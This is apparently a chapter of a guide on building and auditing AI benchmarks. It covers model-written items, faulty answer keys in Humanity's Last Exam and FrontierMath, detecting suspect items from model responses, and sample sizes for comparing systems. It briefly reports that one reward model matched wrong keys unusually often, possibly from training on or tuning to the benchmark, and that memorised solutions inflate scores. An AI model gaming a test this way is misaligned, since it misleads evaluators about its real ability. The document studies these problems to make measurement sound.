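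Researchers who knew the datasets well built contrast sets for ten of them by editing existing items. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edited items would take 17 to 50 hours, but edits to grammatical analyses took about 15 minutes each. The accuracy of leading models of the time fell by 5 to 26 points across the ten datasets. On the four datasets where researchers tested themselves on items that colleagues had edited, human accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edits had not simply made the items unreasonable.

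Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right. On NLVR2, a test of statements about pairs of photographs, the model scored 76.4% on the original items and 61.1% on the edited ones, but its consistency was only 30.1%. With about two edits per original, a model whose errors were unrelated would have a consistency of 0.764 × 0.611² = 28.5%. The reported figure is close to this, so it adds little to the two accuracies, and consistency would be even lower with larger sets.

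The editors did not look at a model's answers while they worked, because this would have biased their edits towards that model's quirks. They do allow trying a model on a handful of early edits to see which kinds of change are worth the effort. A contrast set can show that a system relies on a shortcut, but a system that passes may still rely on one that nobody thought to test.

### Language models as the writers

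A language model can draft thousands of items in the time a crowdworker needs for a few, but without guidance it may write too many on the same topics. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, used quotas to prevent this. They summarised an existing benchmark as a list of topics, typical terms and constraints, then asked a model for a batch of items with set numbers for each topic, answer format and difficulty level. After each batch, a program counted the missing items and requested more of those kinds. If the association asked for 50 drafts and got two on immigration, the program would request more on that topic until it met the quota.

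Human review usually comes next. For *TSNBench* (2026), a test about computer networks that must deliver data on time, a model drafted multiple-choice questions from research documents. Experts accepted, revised or rejected each question, or referred it to colleagues if they were unsure. They removed 387 questions and revised 185. For *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, three experts reviewed a sample of questions in random order, without knowing which settings had produced them. A question counted as usable if at least two experts passed it on all five criteria.

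Zheng and colleagues relied on automatic checks instead. Six models wrote items in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and two more wrote some of the computer science items. A panel of at least ten models answered them, and another model flagged those that seemed ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. Of the 16,669 items, 14,893 passed these checks. Across the six main writers, the share of invalid items ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next.

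Asking for harder items led to more rejections. The checks removed 4% of the items labelled easiest and 20% of those labelled hardest. Only experts could tell whether the writers make more mistakes on hard items or the checking models wrongly reject good items that they can't solve. In the study's human audit, at least one of two raters found a fatal flaw in five of 146 items. But the raters barely agreed on which items were flawed, and on ambiguity they agreed less than they would have by chance.

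Zheng and colleagues also conclude that writers who produce more invalid items write items that are worse at separating strong models from weak ones (correlation −0.62). But the correlation is based on six writers, and one that strong would arise by chance about one time in five. It shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini, which did best on both measures.

The surviving items were also fairly easy. On the English computer science questions, the panel averaged between 85% and 91%, regardless of which model had written them. A quota for difficult items can be filled with items that a model has merely labelled difficult, and such labels are unreliable. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that every model struggled to identify the hard items in a large reading and writing exam. GPT-5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were for test takers.

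Expert approval doesn't establish how difficult a question is either, and a builder can find out only by giving it to the people or systems concerned. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor accepted ChatGPT's alternatives to 24 of 32 questions, and students then scored 74% on those and 83% on the instructor's own. Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) had a better result in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, where a GPT-4o test for a university course was suitably difficult and separated strong from weak students well.

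Models may also do better on tests they wrote themselves. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found this in machine translation, even when they told the models to vary the texts. When each model both wrote the test and graded the answers, every model ranked itself first.

BenchBench's results are less uniform. On the English computer science questions, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions from their own family than on the rest, but Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own questions. Claude's questions were about three points harder for the panel as a whole, which explains only part of that gap. Zheng and colleagues scored 78% of answers by fixed rules, which may be why they saw less favouritism than Xu and colleagues. A builder can limit the problem by using models from several companies to write questions and reporting each system's score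 with and without its own family's questions.

### How ARCH-B cut 2,200 candidates to 354

Programs can generate items without a language model. Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026), in *ARCH-B*, built a test of whether models can recognise the same building in photographs, floor plans and other drawings. A typical item shows a floor plan and asks which of four photographs matches it. They collected 3.9 million images, recorded which building each showed, and wrote rules that assembled 200 candidate items for each of 11 question types. Wrong options chosen at random were often too easy to rule out, so the program picked images that closely resembled the right answer but showed other buildings.

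Four models then attempted the 2,200 candidate questions, and human review covered the 1,013 that at most two models solved. Two researchers examined each question without seeing the individual models' answers, and rejected those with duplicate images, the wrong type of image or no discoverable answer. They also balanced the set, leaving 354 questions.

| Screening models that solved the question | Sent to review | Kept | Share kept |
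|---|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 33 | 22% |
| One | 256 | 77 | 30% |
| Two | 610 | 244 | 40% |

The questions that every model failed were the least likely to be kept. Balancing may explain some of this pattern, but the pattern is also what one would expect if screening for questions that models fail collects faulty ones.

Models that took no part in the screening averaged 29% on the questions that all four screening models had failed and 59% on those that two had solved, so the questions were not hard only for the screening models. However, some of the measured difficulty was due to chance. The four models gave 565 correct answers to the final 354 questions during screening, but three of them alone gave about 645 in the later evaluation, so at least 80 of the recorded failures did not recur. Running each screening model several times would have given a more stable measure of difficulty.

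Ordinary people could not have done the reviewing. Recruits without architectural training scored 35%, compared with 25% for guessing and 84% for the best model. The recruits received a flat fee, so some may not have tried hard.

### What carries over from crowdworkers to models

Contrast sets should work just as well on model-written items, because the method requires only an item and an expert who knows what would change its answer. The lesson of OCNLI probably applies to models too. Xu and colleagues found that each model's texts shared a recognisable style despite instructions to vary them, so a model told to avoid one giveaway phrase may well use another. Choosing writers carefully also seems worthwhile, since invalid items differed fourfold between the models in BenchBench.

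Bonuses have no obvious equivalent for a language model, but an expert can add feedback to the prompt, where it affects every later item. The 2021 results don't show that such feedback would make the items harder, though. The crowdworkers already understood the passages better than the models did, and feedback helped them use that advantage. A language model writing items has no such advantage over a stronger model that will take the test. A few hours of training also wouldn't enable a crowdworker to write good questions on immigration law.

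Replacing the expert reviewers with models is riskier. For *MotiveBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about people's motives, three model reviewers commented on each question's logic, answer and difficulty until they had no further comments. The crowd-feedback group in Nangia and colleagues' trial used a similar process and failed because its graders were unreliable. Current models may well grade better than those workers did, but a dataset builder should first compare the models' grades with experts' on a sample.

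None of these studies randomly assigned language models to write with or without expert feedback. The association could run that experiment by having one model draft two sets of immigration questions from the same call records, with a lawyer commenting on each batch of one set. Each set would need more than 100 usable questions. With 100 per set and accuracy around 80%, a difference would have to reach 11 points to be statistically significant, and the effects in the 2021 studies were about four to seven points.

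## Checking questions and answer keys

Some items will be faulty no matter who writes them. The bar association's lawyers would probably encounter the three problems that Bowman and Dahl distinguished, each of which needs a different repair: wrong answer keys, unclear questions and legitimate disagreement.

A wrong key might allow a landlord to give one month's notice when the statute requires two. The association should correct the key, rescore every system it has tested, and check the writer's other items, because someone who misread the statute once may have done so again.

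An underspecified question leaves out a fact needed to answer it, such as whether the tenant told her landlord that the heating had failed. Adding the missing fact usually solves the problem. If that fact gives away the answer or changes which rule the question tests, the association should replace the question.

When lawyers legitimately disagree about an answer, changing the key would only replace one opinion with another. The association can accept either ruling, or ask systems to predict how a panel of lawyers split. Deleting every such item would limit the test to settled law, but callers also ask about unsettled law.

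To tell these faults apart, the association could have two lawyers answer an item without seeing the key, then show each the key and the other's reasoning. If both reject the key for the same reason, the key is probably wrong. If they assumed different facts, the question is underspecified. If they agree on the facts and neither changes their mind, the disagreement is probably legitimate.

Even specialists can find it hard to classify the fault in an item. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a large benchmark of academic questions, concerns speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the second model would accept the draft if the same model did both jobs. The key's answer was less than 100%, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues,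 2026) changed the answer to exactly 100%, which follows from the definition of the algorithm, and classed the fault as a wrong key. But an engineer could defend the original answer, so the fault may instead be that the question didn't specify whether it meant the algorithm or an actual machine.

### What faulty keys do to a score

Let r be the share of items with faulty keys, a the system's accuracy on the sound items, and b the rate at which its answers match the faulty keys. Then

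observed score = (1 − r)a + rb

With r = 0.18, a = 0.9 and b = 0, the score is 0.82 × 0.9 = 73.8%. The key accounts for 18 of the roughly 26 points lost, so even a perfect system would score only 82%.

Faulty keys also shrink the score differences between systems. Two systems that score 90% and 95% on sound items would score 73.8% and 77.9% on this test, so the gap falls from 5 points to 4.1.

The rate b can differ between systems. A system may match a faulty key by luck, because it makes the same mistake as the writer, or because the key was in its training data. Suppose a weaker system answers 80% of the sound items correctly and matches half of the faulty keys. It scores 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 74.6%, slightly higher than the system that answers 90% of the sound items correctly.

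### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, with 41% in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

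Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to human review.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their subjects. Each question received one to three reviews in a first round, and organisers and reviewers then approved the better ones. The organisers expected reviewers to check that questions followed the guidelines, but not to verify every solution in full. The screening selected questions on which models disagreed with the key, and for most of them nobody was responsible for finding out whether the models or the key was right. As the earlier calculation showed, selecting questions this way concentrates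 wrong keys.

The organisers recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, used the results to remove or revise similar faulty questions, and repeated the audit on another 200. They estimated that experts disagreed with the final answer key on 15.4% of the public set. They also paid outsiders to report errors.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that 29% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The HLE organisers then reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that about 18% were faulty. Much of the gap comes from how many reviewers had to fault a question before it was counted. When the organisers counted a question as faulty if a single expert dissented, their figure rose to 25%.

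They give three reasons for not relying on a single dissenter. Sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that supported the key. Some answers came from contributors' own experiments and were hard to confirm from the literature. Some multiple-choice questions asked for the most plausible listed option, but outside reviewers looked for an answer that was true in its own right.

The old papers are a good reason to use several reviewers and let the question writer reply. The other two reasons are weaker defences of the questions. If the evidence for an answer exists only in one contributor's laboratory, nobody else can tell whether the answer is surprising but true or a mistake. If the writer wants the most plausible option, the question is underspecified unless it includes that instruction.

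### Repairing the exam

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the written explanation. Several models each attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts then decided whether it was sound. They passed 668 questions without changes. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and in-house experts chose or combined them. The team repaired 1,143 questions this way and could not establish whether the remaining 689 were correct.

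The number of wrong keys is lower than 1,143, because many of those questions had errors only in the explanation, which does not affect scoring. The published scores imply that the question or answer changed in about 26% of the text-only questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on all the text-only questions and 29.9 points on the changed ones, and 7.8 / 29.9 is about 26%. The figures for four other models give the same share.

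Most models gained 7 to 10 points overall, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. The seven models in the results table stayed in the same order, apart from one broken tie, but some gaps narrowed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

Solving the dilution formula for a, with r = 0.26, gives each model's accuracy on the unchanged questions. The table compares this with accuracy on the changed questions for the five models whose figures are consistent with the 26% share.

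| Model | Unchanged questions | Changed questions, before repair | Changed questions, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36% | 14% | 48% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24% | 8% | 43% |

All five models scored higher on the repaired questions than on the unchanged ones, Grok by 19 points. HLE's selection rule could explain this. It accepted only questions that models got wrong according to the key, so an easy question could get in if its key was wrong. Once repaired, such questions should be easier than those whose keys were correct from the start. The unchanged questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which probably have wrong keys that lower scores.

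The repair process may also have favoured answers that models already gave. The model that proposed corrections saw earlier models' answers to the same question, and agreement among several models may persuade an unsure expert. Zhai and colleagues could send a question back to experts when strong models repeatedly gave answers that differed from the key, but this check would not flag a wrong key that the models agreed with. Even if every repair was right, fixing mainly the errors that lowered models' scores would make those scores too high.

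Zhai and colleagues did not treat agreement among models as proof, and experts made the final decisions. They also report that models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better after the repairs, but this is weak evidence because changing the key to match models' confident answers would have the same effect. Confidence also rose by about 2 to 11 points when the team repaired faulty question wording, which is more reassuring because confidence does not depend on the key. A direct test would be to give a random sample of repaired questions to experts who have seen neither the key nor any model's answer, and count how often they reach the new answer.

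The repairs also narrowed the exam's coverage. The team repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually determine what is correct. In engineering and the humanities, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the questions that failed the first check remained uncertain. The 1,811 sound or repaired questions make a more reliable exam, but with far fewer questions on engineering and the humanities.

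The advice line could lose coverage in the same way. Suppose its lawyers cannot verify 40 of the 100 immigration items, and system A gets 30 of the 100 right, including 4 of those 40. Dropping the 40 raises its immigration score from 30% to 43%, because (30 − 4) / 60 ≈ 0.43. Weighting by subject would not correct this, since the remaining 60 items do not represent immigration calls. The association would do better to report how many items it could not verify in each subject, and to hire specialists for the subjects with the most unverified items.

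### Errors without adversarial selection

Hard benchmarks also contain errors for reasons other than adversarial selection. Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for correctness before Epoch AI used it. But according to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI expected most of these flags to be right and had people check them.

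The following month it released a second version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". All the models' scores rose, and their ranking stayed similar.

Adversarial selection is unlikely to explain most of these errors. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%), where it describes no selection by model failure. In Tier 4, where some writers were paid for problems that o4-mini failed to solve, it corrected or removed 19 of 50 (38%), a difference well within chance. It removed 14% of the problems in Tier 4 compared with 2% in Tiers 1 to 3, perhaps because errors in the hardest problems are harder to repair.

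SWE-bench Verified also had many faults that did not come from selecting tasks that models fail. Its 500 programming tasks come from real open-source projects, and automated tests decide whether a system's code is correct. Software developers screened the tasks for OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded in February 2026, after an audit, that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the audited tests rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

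These two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that is not in the task description, a system that solves the problem independently will fail, while one that has memorised the original programmer's solution will use the right name and pass. Memorisation raises b in the dilution formula, so a high score on such tasks may mean that the system has seen the answers.

Difficulty alone could produce many of the errors in hard benchmarks. If a writer makes an unnoticed slip in 2% of the steps of a solution, a 20-step solution will be wrong 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). Fewer people can check a long solution, too. Easier benchmarks seem to have fewer errors. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites audits that found errors in about 6% of questions in heavily used parts of MMLU and about 3% of items in ten popular image benchmarks.

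These rates are not strictly comparable. FrontierMath's 42% counts every problem that Epoch AI corrected or removed, while HLE's 15.4% counts questions on which experts still disagreed with the key after discussion. To measure the effect of adversarial selection, a builder would need to audit both the questions that models solved and the questions that they failed, all from the same writers. HLE's organisers could do this if they kept the questions that models solved during submission.

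### Using response patterns to find suspect items

Having several experts re-solve every item is usually too expensive, but builders can use models' answers to decide which items to check first. Stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones on a sound item, but the pattern may reverse if the key is wrong. For example, on a four-option legal item, ten weak models that guess might match the wrong key two or three times, while ten strong models all choose the same other option.

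In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) measured this pattern. They used 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks to estimate each model's ability. For each item, they fitted one curve in which the strongest models almost always match the key and another in which they almost never do. They flagged items that the second curve fitted better and ranked them by the difference in fit.

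They dropped items on which the models tied or all gave the same answer, and flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164. To check the flags, they had GPT-5.4 weigh several strong models' opinions of each item. By that standard, 95% of the 200 most suspect items had wrong keys, not counting items that were a matter of opinion. Of all the flagged items, 81% had wrong keys or were a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

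One flagged item asked about business etiquette in Japan, and its keyed answer was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Many of the errors came from mechanical rules for labelling answers. Others were copied from older datasets, and some items had no single best answer.

A builder can get most of the benefit without fitting any curves. When items were ranked by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, 91.5% of the top 200 were real errors. Counting all the models equally lowered the figure to 73.5%, so most of the information comes from the strong models' answers. The full method needs a fairly large panel of models. Of the 100 items it ranked most suspect, 98% were real errors with all 114 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

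The bar association should expect more false alarms, because it has only 300 items. If 15 of them have wrong keys, a list of the 100 most suspect will contain mostly sound items, however good the method is. A list of 20 or 30 would be more useful.

Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not to change its key, because a sound item can produce the same reversed pattern. For example, an immigration question might depend on a little-known exception. Weak systems guess, so a quarter of them match the key, while strong systems all confidently apply the general rule and get it wrong. Deleting the item automatically would remove one of the best questions in the test.

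The evidence for the method is also weakest for the items where it is most needed. The reference labels came from a strong model, which may make the same mistakes as the other models. Land and Bikel flagged six of the 165 items in GPQA Diamond, the study's only expert-written science test. They thought those items were too hard to judge without specialists, so they counted every GPQA key as correct.

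Flagged items can also reveal which systems have an unusually high b. On preference benchmarks, where models choose the better of several responses, one reward model (a model that scores answers for use in training others) agreed with 78% of the keys that Land and Bikel's method had flagged, compared with 38% for its peers. The model may have been trained on the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it to do well on that benchmark, but it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

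### Checking the hardest items first

As systems improve, items with faulty keys make up a growing share of those they still fail, even if no one selected the items because systems failed them. Tang and colleagues found this pattern in RankJudge, a test of AI judges. Each item is a pair of conversations, one with a deliberate flaw. The judge has to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. After automated checks, 703 pairs remained on which the judges' results differed. The researchers examined a random 120 of these and found 17 ambiguous or mislabelled, mostly among the pairs that the judges found hardest.

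They therefore dropped the hardest 5% of pairs (34) from the published test. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this may also have removed sound pairs that separate the best judges. Keeping all 34 would have left the ranking of the 21 judges almost unchanged (a rank correlation of at least 0.997). On a test where scores are near the maximum, however, a few items could decide the ranking. Reviewing the 34 pairs by hand would have taken less than a third of the work of the 120-pair audit and kept the sound ones.

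The bar association could apply the same idea by having two lawyers re-solve every item that most strong systems fail, without telling them what the systems answered. It should also give them some items where the systems' answers match the key, because lawyers who know that every item is suspect may look for faults until they find them. Errors that the systems share with the key will also turn up only among these added items.

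Reviewing only the suspect items cannot show how many items in the whole test are faulty. Suppose the lawyers examine all 40 suspect items and find 24 faulty, then examine a random 60 of the other 260 and find three faulty. That 5% rate suggests about 13 faulty items among the 260. The estimated total is 37, or 12% of the test, with a standard error of about two percentage points. Counting only the 24 faulty suspect items would give 8%, and applying the suspect items' error rate to the whole test would give 60%.

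In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of estimate on models' answers rather than answer keys, but the arithmetic is the same. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by the model's stated confidence and simulated checking 200 of them. The estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.6 points with equal numbers from each group, and by 2.5 points with numbers proportional to group size. Proportional sampling did better because most answers fell into a few large groups.

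They also asked whether a second model could do the checking. People still have to check a sample to find out how often that model accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, and this can take more work than checking the answers directly. Across 56 pairings of a tested model with a checking model, only six reduced the number of human checks on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, a test with images. One checking model judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required about four times as many human checks as checking without it.

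## Calculating how many items are needed

The advice line test has 300 items because that is how many the association could afford. Whether 300 are enough depends on whether its managers want to know how often one system would be right, which of two systems is better, or which subjects a system can handle. Comparing systems and reporting on separate subjects usually take more items than estimating one overall score.

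### Estimating one score

The standard-error formula from the first section gives the precision of a single score. The three test sizes below come from FrontierMath Tier 4, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Items | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 88% | 5.0 points | 78% to 98% |
| 198 | 90% | 2.1 points | 86% to 94% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 1.0 point | 48% to 52% |

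To plan a test, a builder chooses the margin of error m and solves the formula for n:

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

For a system with 81% accuracy and a margin of 3 points, n is about 660, or about 480 if the association samples each subject in proportion to its share of calls. Halving the margin requires four times as many items. A builder who can't estimate the accuracy in advance can use p = 50%, where the variance is largest, which gives about 1,070 items for a 3-point margin.

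The acceptable margin of error depends on the decision. If the managers would accept any system that is right on at least 70% of calls, 300 items are plenty for a system that scores 81%. If their threshold is 80%, even 2,600 items would leave a margin of 1.5 points and probably wouldn't show whether the system meets it.

### Comparing two systems on the same items

Two systems that take the same test find many of the same items easy or hard, and a comparison can use this. Give each item a value of +1 if only system A gets it right, −1 if only system B does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average value is D, the difference in accuracy. If d is the share of items on which the two systems' results differ, the variance of a single value is d − D², so

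SE of the difference = √( (d − D²) / n )

If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, the measured one would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting D equal to 2.80 standard errors and dropping D², which is usually tiny next to d, gives

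n ≈ 7.85 d / D²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding.

| Accuracies | Share of items with different results (d) | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 81% | 31% (unrelated mistakes) | 24,600 |
| 80% and 81% | 10% | 7,850 |
| 80% and 81% | 5% | 3,900 |
| 98% and 98.1% | 3.8% (unrelated mistakes) | 300,000 |
| 98% and 98.1% | 1% | 78,500 |

If two systems' mistakes are unrelated, testing them on the same items is no better than testing each on different items. Two versions of one model usually share many mistakes, so a developer checking a small update needs fewer items than a buyer comparing two vendors' models.

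The few thousand items that Bowman and Dahl allowed for distinguishing 80% accuracy from 81% fit a d of about 5%. They allowed a hundred times as many for distinguishing 98% from 98.1%, which would require d to stay at 5%, but two systems that fail 2% and 1.9% of the items can differ on at most 3.9% of them. If the systems share about three-quarters of their mistakes in both comparisons, d falls from 10% to 1% and the number of items rises tenfold. That is still 78,500 items, which no team of experts could write. Bowman and Dahl nevertheless expected much of the future value of reliable test sets to come from measuring such small improvements between highly accurate systems.

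A builder can estimate d by running both systems on a pilot set, but the estimate will be rough. If the results differ on 10 of 100 pilot items, the true value of d could plausibly be from 5.5% to 17%, so detecting a one-point difference could take between 4,300 and 13,700 items.

For an existing test, the same formula gives the smallest difference it can reliably detect, D ≈ 2.80 × √(d / n). With 300 items and a d of 10%, that is about 5 points. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, two models near 95% that differ on 5% of the questions would need to be about 4.4 points apart for the test to reliably detect the difference. That leaves almost no room to detect an improvement, because a model at 95% can gain at most 5 points.

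### Reporting each subject separately

If the association wants to report on each subject, it needs enough items for each one. On 100 immigration items, the gap between systems A and C (30% against 45%) was significant. But if that is the true gap, a test of that size has only a 60% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 160 items if the systems' mistakes are unrelated, or about 97 if their results differ on 30% of the items.

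Reporting each subject separately also creates more chances for false alarms. If two systems are equally good in all three subjects, the chance that at least one subject shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With the 44 occupations in GDPval, a reader should expect about two false differences. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For three subjects, this raises the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 7.85 to about 10.5, so each subject needs a third more items.

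### Related items and repeated runs

These formulas assume that items are independent. Suppose instead that the association takes five questions from each of 60 long calls. A system that misreads the caller's tenancy agreement may get all five wrong. If answers within a call have a correlation ρ and each call supplies m questions, the variance of the score increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.3 and m = 5, the factor is 2.2, so the 300 questions are worth about 136 independent ones, and the standard error at 81% rises from 2.3 to 3.4 points. However many questions the association takes from those 60 calls, they can never be worth more than 200 independent ones (60 / 0.3), so it should sample more calls instead.

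Real groups vary in size, and builders rarely know ρ, but they can calculate a clustered standard error directly from the results. They subtract the overall average score from each item's score, then sum these deviations within each group. They square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. To compare two systems, they do the same with the +1, 0 and −1 values.

Results from repeated runs of the same item are also correlated. Suppose a system averages 80%, and half of the variance in its results comes from luck on each run and half from differences between items. On 300 items, a single run gives a standard error of 2.3 points, and three runs per item reduce it to 1.9. Running 900 different items once each would reduce it to 1.3, so treating three runs of 300 items as 900 items understates the error. Repeats make most sense when a new item costs far more than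 another run, as in FrontierMath.

The model also has to generate a new response for each repeat. In an experiment described below, the service that passed requests to the models initially returned a stored copy of the earlier response for 99.8% of the repeats. A researcher who didn't notice would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly consistent.

### Very small tests

GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range of 92.8% to 102.3%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. If Astra had solved all 41, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that it could never fail a similar problem. For a system whose true accuracy is 95%, the interval from 41 items contains the true value only about 87% of the time, mainly because the system has a 12% chance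 of a perfect score.

The formula fails because it estimates the variance from the observed score, and an observed score near 100% makes the variance look too small. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true accuracies are compatible with the result. With z = 1.96, its limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 40 out of 41, this method gives a range of 87.4% to 99.6%, and for 41 out of 41 it gives 91.4% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that starts by assuming every accuracy is equally likely gives nearly the same range for 40 out of 41, 87.4% to 99.4%. A common rule of thumb is to trust the usual formula only with at least ten right and ten wrong answers. A 198-item test on which systems score 96% doesn't meet this standard, because each system gets only about eight items wrong.

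The exact McNemar test can be used to compare two systems on a small dataset. It ignores the items that both systems solve or both fail. If the systems are equally good, each remaining item is equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all the remaining items favour the same system by chance is then 6% (2 × 0.5⁵) for five items and 3% for six. So on a dataset of any size, a system must solve at least six items that the other fails before its lead is significant at the 5% level.

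On the Vals AI leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, the first-place model answered six more questions correctly than the seventeenth. That difference is significant only if the top model got every question right that the seventeenth did. If it missed even one of them, the questions that only one model got right would split seven to one at best, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 7% of the time. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra solved ten more problems than Claude Opus 5 and missed only one, so the split must be ten to nothing or eleven to one. Either would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

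### TASTE and its 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Each of its 92 items is a pair of proposals, and the model predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was 60% accurate, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

The 92 items are not independent because of how the team built the test. Treating them as independent gives standard errors of 5.1 points for Fable's score and 4.5 points for the researchers', which would make the 17-point gap look solid, at about 2.5 standard errors.

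Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then paired proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. This gave 166 pairs, 40 of which contained the same proposal. Limiting each proposal to ten pairs left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. One researcher's preferences determined the correct answers for 38 pairs, and another's for 27.

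Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so if Fable misjudges one of them, it may get several pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs without these four proposals, Fable scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, which leaves a gap of 8 points with a standard error of at least 9. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, scored 56% on the full set but only about 40% on these 52 pairs.

The 77% is itself uncertain. Baig and colleagues estimated it from 85 pairs, because the other researchers' scores were tied on the remaining seven. In most pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, so the team often compared one researcher's score for the first proposal with another researcher's score for the second. The figure also depends on which pairs the team dropped to stay within the limit of ten. When they made part of that choice at random, the figure ranged from 70% to 82%.

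It is also hard to tell whether Fable did better than guessing. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. The models are not independent, so a top score that high is somewhat less likely to happen by luck. Fable's score also rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is further evidence that it did better than guessing. That rise is 2.1 standard errors if the two settings gave different results on 30% of the pairs, and 1.8 if they differed on 40%.

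Results on smaller parts of the test are even less certain. Baig and colleagues found that models scored 17 points higher on pairs answering the same research question when the question was hidden. There are only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three pairs per model. Averaging over many models reduces the noise in their answers, but not the uncertainty from using so few pairs, because every model saw the same 18.

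TASTE gives good evidence that no model tested by August 2026 could reliably reproduce these researchers' clear preferences. Fable's interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and allowing for the repeated proposals would widen it, but its upper end would still be far below 100%. The test can't be used to rank the models. It also doesn't cover close calls, because the team kept only pairs with a large difference in scores.

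They were so selective because researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a stated preference only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, and about 80% when the scores also differed by at least two points. It is unclear how much of this is due to the discussions, since strong-confidence preferences already had 59% agreement before them. The procedure selects items on which the expert's judgment is clear, without considering which ones models fail.

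To distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses, the team would need about 194 independent pairs for 80% power. They could easily form more pairs from the same proposals and the same two researchers, but this would mostly measure more precisely how well models predict those two people's tastes.

### Splitting the error between items, judges, prompts and runs

The same problem arises when a language model does the grading. The association might ask systems to write advice in their own words and have an AI judge decide whether each answer is acceptable. Suppose the choice of judge typically moves the score by 2 points in either direction. With 300 items and a system at 81%, a confidence interval that ignores this contains the true score about 86% of the time. With 10,000 items it does so only 29% of the time, because the interval is narrower but the judge's error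 is still typically 2 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same decline in simulations.

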